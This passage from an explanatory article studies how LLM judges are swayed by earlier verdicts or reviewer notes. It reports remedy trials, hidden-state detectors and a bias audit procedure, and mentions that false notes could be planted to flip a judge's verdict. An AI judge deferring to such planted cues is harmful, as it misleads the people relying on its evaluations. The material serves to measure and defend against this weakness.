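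Temkit's less demanding option is to mix good and bad items within one conversation. Verdicts didn't drift in its test, but this is weak evidence that mixing helps, because verdicts on alternating good and bad items have no reason to drift. The verdicts also differed overall from those in fresh conversations. Temkit describes the difference as a shift towards "no", but the direction is doubtful for the same reason as in its main experiment. A team that doesn't know which items are good can't alternate them, so it would have to shuffle them instead.

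Another option is to use fresh conversations only for close calls, which earlier verdicts affect most. A judge could process everything in batches, and a program could then resubmit each item whose "yes" and "no" had similar probabilities in its own conversation. This would miss items that earlier verdicts had pushed from doubtful to confident.

Making the judge less random doesn't seem to help. Temkit reran GPT-4.1 Nano on code at two lower temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Negative histories shifted its verdicts by 28 percentage points at the two lower settings and 11 at the normal one, though the difference could be due to chance.

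### Warnings and checks

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using their confident expert's note, which always contradicted the judge's first verdict.

The first remedy added a line to the system instruction warning that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second required the judge to work out the criteria for success, cite an observation for each, and pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them. The third was a short guide drawn from the judge's past runs, with advice such as verifying claims and sticking to the literal requirements. The last was a second pass, without tools, that reviewed only "fail" verdicts and overturned any that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

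The table shows how often the note turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and how often it corrected a wrong one. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how reliable notes can be before the remedy lowers accuracy.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful corrections | Improves accuracy if fewer than this share of contradicting notes are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 42% |
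| Required evidence | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 67% |

The warning needed the fewest resources and prevented the most harm. Brown and colleagues say that the remedies reduced helpful corrections even more than harmful flips. This is true of the first three remedies when measured in percentage points, but the warning removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the corrections (60%).

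Requiring evidence worked surprisingly badly. It prevented few harmful flips, and it also prevented more than a third of the corrections. This may be because a judge inclined to agree with a note can usually find some requirement to mark as unmet. One judge, for example, confirmed that all 21 files had moved, then objected to how the agent had categorised them.

The second pass is the only one of the four methods aimed specifically at false alarms, and it kept nearly all the corrections. But it prevented only 2 of the 18 points, and with rates that small, rounding makes its 67% very rough. It should catch a judge that cites only the expert's word, but it would probably miss the one that failed an answer for calling an erhu a huqin, because that judge named a specific fault.

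Brown and colleagues call these figures optimistic because they wrote the warning and the guidance knowing the misleading cue would be an earlier verdict from an authority. A developer who didn't know the cue's form would probably do worse. The trial also used only Sonnet, which had the lowest overall flip rate of their four judges. The published rates combine failure notes with success notes, so they don't show whether any remedy reduced the asymmetry or only the judge's general deference.

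*The Judge Can Debias Itself* describes another kind of second pass.

In this 2026 paper's method, a critic, which can be the judge itself, writes an analysis of possible bias in the first verdict. The judge then decides again after reading both the verdict and the analysis. The prompt tells the judge to use its own judgment, but earlier verdicts and critics' notes are the kinds of text that sway judges, so a developer should test whether the second decision also weighs bad signals more than good ones.

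### When a note is worth showing

The trial's rates also allow a comparison with hiding the notes altogether. Suppose that a note contradicts what the judge would have decided alone, and that such notes are right a fraction *q* of the time. The average change in accuracy, compared with hiding them, is:

no warning: 0.30*q* − 0.18(1 − *q*)

with the warning: 0.12*q* − 0.05(1 − *q*)

If fewer than about 29% of contradicting notes are right, hiding them is best. Between 29% and 42%, it is best to show them with the warning, and above 42%, to show them without it. The warning would therefore make a judge worse if the judge's reviewers were right in half of their disagreements with it.

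These thresholds are rough because they assume that false alarms and misses are equally bad and that real notes change the judge's verdict as often as the experimental ones did. They also depend on the mix of tasks. In the main experiment, Sonnet's rates were 11% for harmful flips and 33% for corrections. At those rates, showing unguarded notes would beat hiding them once 25% were right, compared with 38% at the trial's rates. A team should calculate the threshold from its own figures, which takes only a minute once it has them.

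### Detecting an unfair score

A judge's stated reasons don't reliably reveal whether a cue influenced its verdict, and mentioning a cue doesn't prevent that influence. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the dates on two explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its verdicts, but its choices shifted by 32 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues instead used the judge's hidden states. They had already found directions along which unfavourable labels shifted these states in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained a simple predictor that used the states' positions along these directions at each layer to estimate whether a label would make the judge lower an answer's score by at least one point.

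The predictor's accuracy is measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that it gives a higher risk rating to a random answer whose score the label lowered than to a random answer whose score the label didn't lower, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on, its AUC was 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only the text of the answers, had an AUC of about 0.63. A more complex predictor did better on the training benchmarks (0.90) but worse on the new ones (0.75), probably because it had learned details of particular subjects.

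The comparison favours the hidden states because GPT-4o-mini had no training for the task, while the predictor learned from many labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

An AUC of 0.82 also leaves plenty of mistakes. A predictor of that quality might catch 70% of the unfair scores while flagging 22% of the fair ones. If 100 of 1,000 scores were unfair, it would flag 70 of them and 198 fair ones. The predictor could help in choosing which verdicts to recheck, but it isn't accurate enough to change scores automatically. Xu and colleagues trained it to find lowered scores, so it doesn't identify scores that a favourable cue has raised.

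The method needs access to the numbers inside the model while it runs. A team running an open-weight judge on its own computers has that access, but customers of a commercial model normally receive only its text and perhaps some word probabilities. Each judge also needs its own predictor. A team that knows where the cue is can use a simpler test that works on any model, which is to judge the item again without the cue.

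A developer with access to the hidden states can also correct scores by subtracting the bias direction. This removed 45% to 54% of the shift for three kinds of label when Xu and colleagues tested it on answers they hadn't used to estimate the direction. When they also required the answers to stay in nearly the same order, it removed 38% to 45%. They tried it only on answers whose scores had dropped by at least 2 points because of a label, and a developer would first have to find those answers.

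### Correcting for the cue

Developers already have a standard correction for a judge's preference for the first or second answer in a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends judging each pair in both orders, accepting the verdict if it stays the same and recording a tie if it changes. A team could similarly judge each item twice, once with a favourable note and once with an unfavourable one. The note isn't deciding the verdict if it stays the same, but an item whose verdict changes needs a closer look.

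Averaging the two scores works less well. In the earlier example, an answer scored 6 without a label, 4 with an unfavourable one and 6.5 with a favourable one. The average of the last two is 5.25, which is 0.75 too low, or half the 1.5-point difference between the two labels' effects. Averaging cancels these effects only if they are equally strong, in which case there is no asymmetry to correct. Scoring the answer without a label gives the 6 directly. Position effects can't be removed this way, because a pair of answers must be shown in some order.

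A better way to use a real note is to withhold it from the judge and combine the two opinions afterwards, weighting the note by the reviewer's past accuracy. If a reviewer has reported failure on 60 of 100 bad runs and 20 of 100 good ones, a report of failure has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of bad work (60/20), and a report of success has a ratio of 2 in favour of good work (80/40).

If the judge alone puts the chance of success at 90%, the odds of failure are 1 to 9. The reviewer's report of failure triples those odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance of failure, so the run should still pass. If the judge had been only 60% sure of success, the same report would raise the chance of failure to 67%, and the run should fail. For the migrated customer records, where the judge was 99% sure after counting the rows, the report would still leave a 97% chance of success, but the judge that saw the expert's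 note returned a "no".

The calculation is reliable only if the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's. With only 100 good runs in the record, the true rate of false complaints could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%, which would put the likelihood ratio between about 2 and 5. The record also has to be recent, especially if someone might be planting false notes.

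Using opposing cues to correct a judge's verdicts and weighting notes by the reviewer's record are both supported more by reasoning than by trials. Xu and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Marioriyad and colleagues all used opposing cues, but to measure a judge's reaction, not to correct its verdicts. Brown and colleagues conclude that judges need to learn when to credit a note, not to ignore every note, but their trial did not include weighting notes by a reviewer's record.

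### A minimal audit

An evaluation team can measure its own judge's asymmetry with a few hundred items and no access to the model's hidden states.

1. Collect about 100 good and 100 bad pieces of work from the team's own pipeline, with outcomes that tests or people have confirmed. Include some close calls. If the judge can't tell the good from the bad without any cue, fix that first.
2. Write a failure note and a success note in the form that real notes take, with the same source and confidence, and a neutral note of similar length, such as "A reviewer has read this run."
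3. Judge every item in a fresh conversation under five conditions: no note, no note again, the neutral note, the failure note and the success note. Run each condition three times and take the majority verdict. This comes to 3,000 runs. A team with a slow agentic judge could start with one run per condition, at the cost of more noise.
4. Give both notes to good and bad work alike, so that the results include the corrections as well as the damage.
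5. Count how many correct verdicts each note overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected, and subtract the changes that occurred between the two sets of runs without a note. Report the counts as well as the percentages. With 100 verdicts and a flip rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a small difference between the two notes means little.
6. If the judge gives scores or probabilities, report the average shift for each note too, in log-odds where possible, and compare good and bad work on which the judge was equally confident.
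7. Repeat the failure and success notes with the chosen remedy in place. A remedy that reduces harmful flips from failure notes but not from success notes has changed the balance between false alarms and misses, which may or may not suit the job.
8. Publish the exact prompts, the model version and separate results for each judge. Guerra and colleagues' judges reacted in opposite directions to the same context, and an average would have hidden this.

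The team should run the audit again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the source of the notes.
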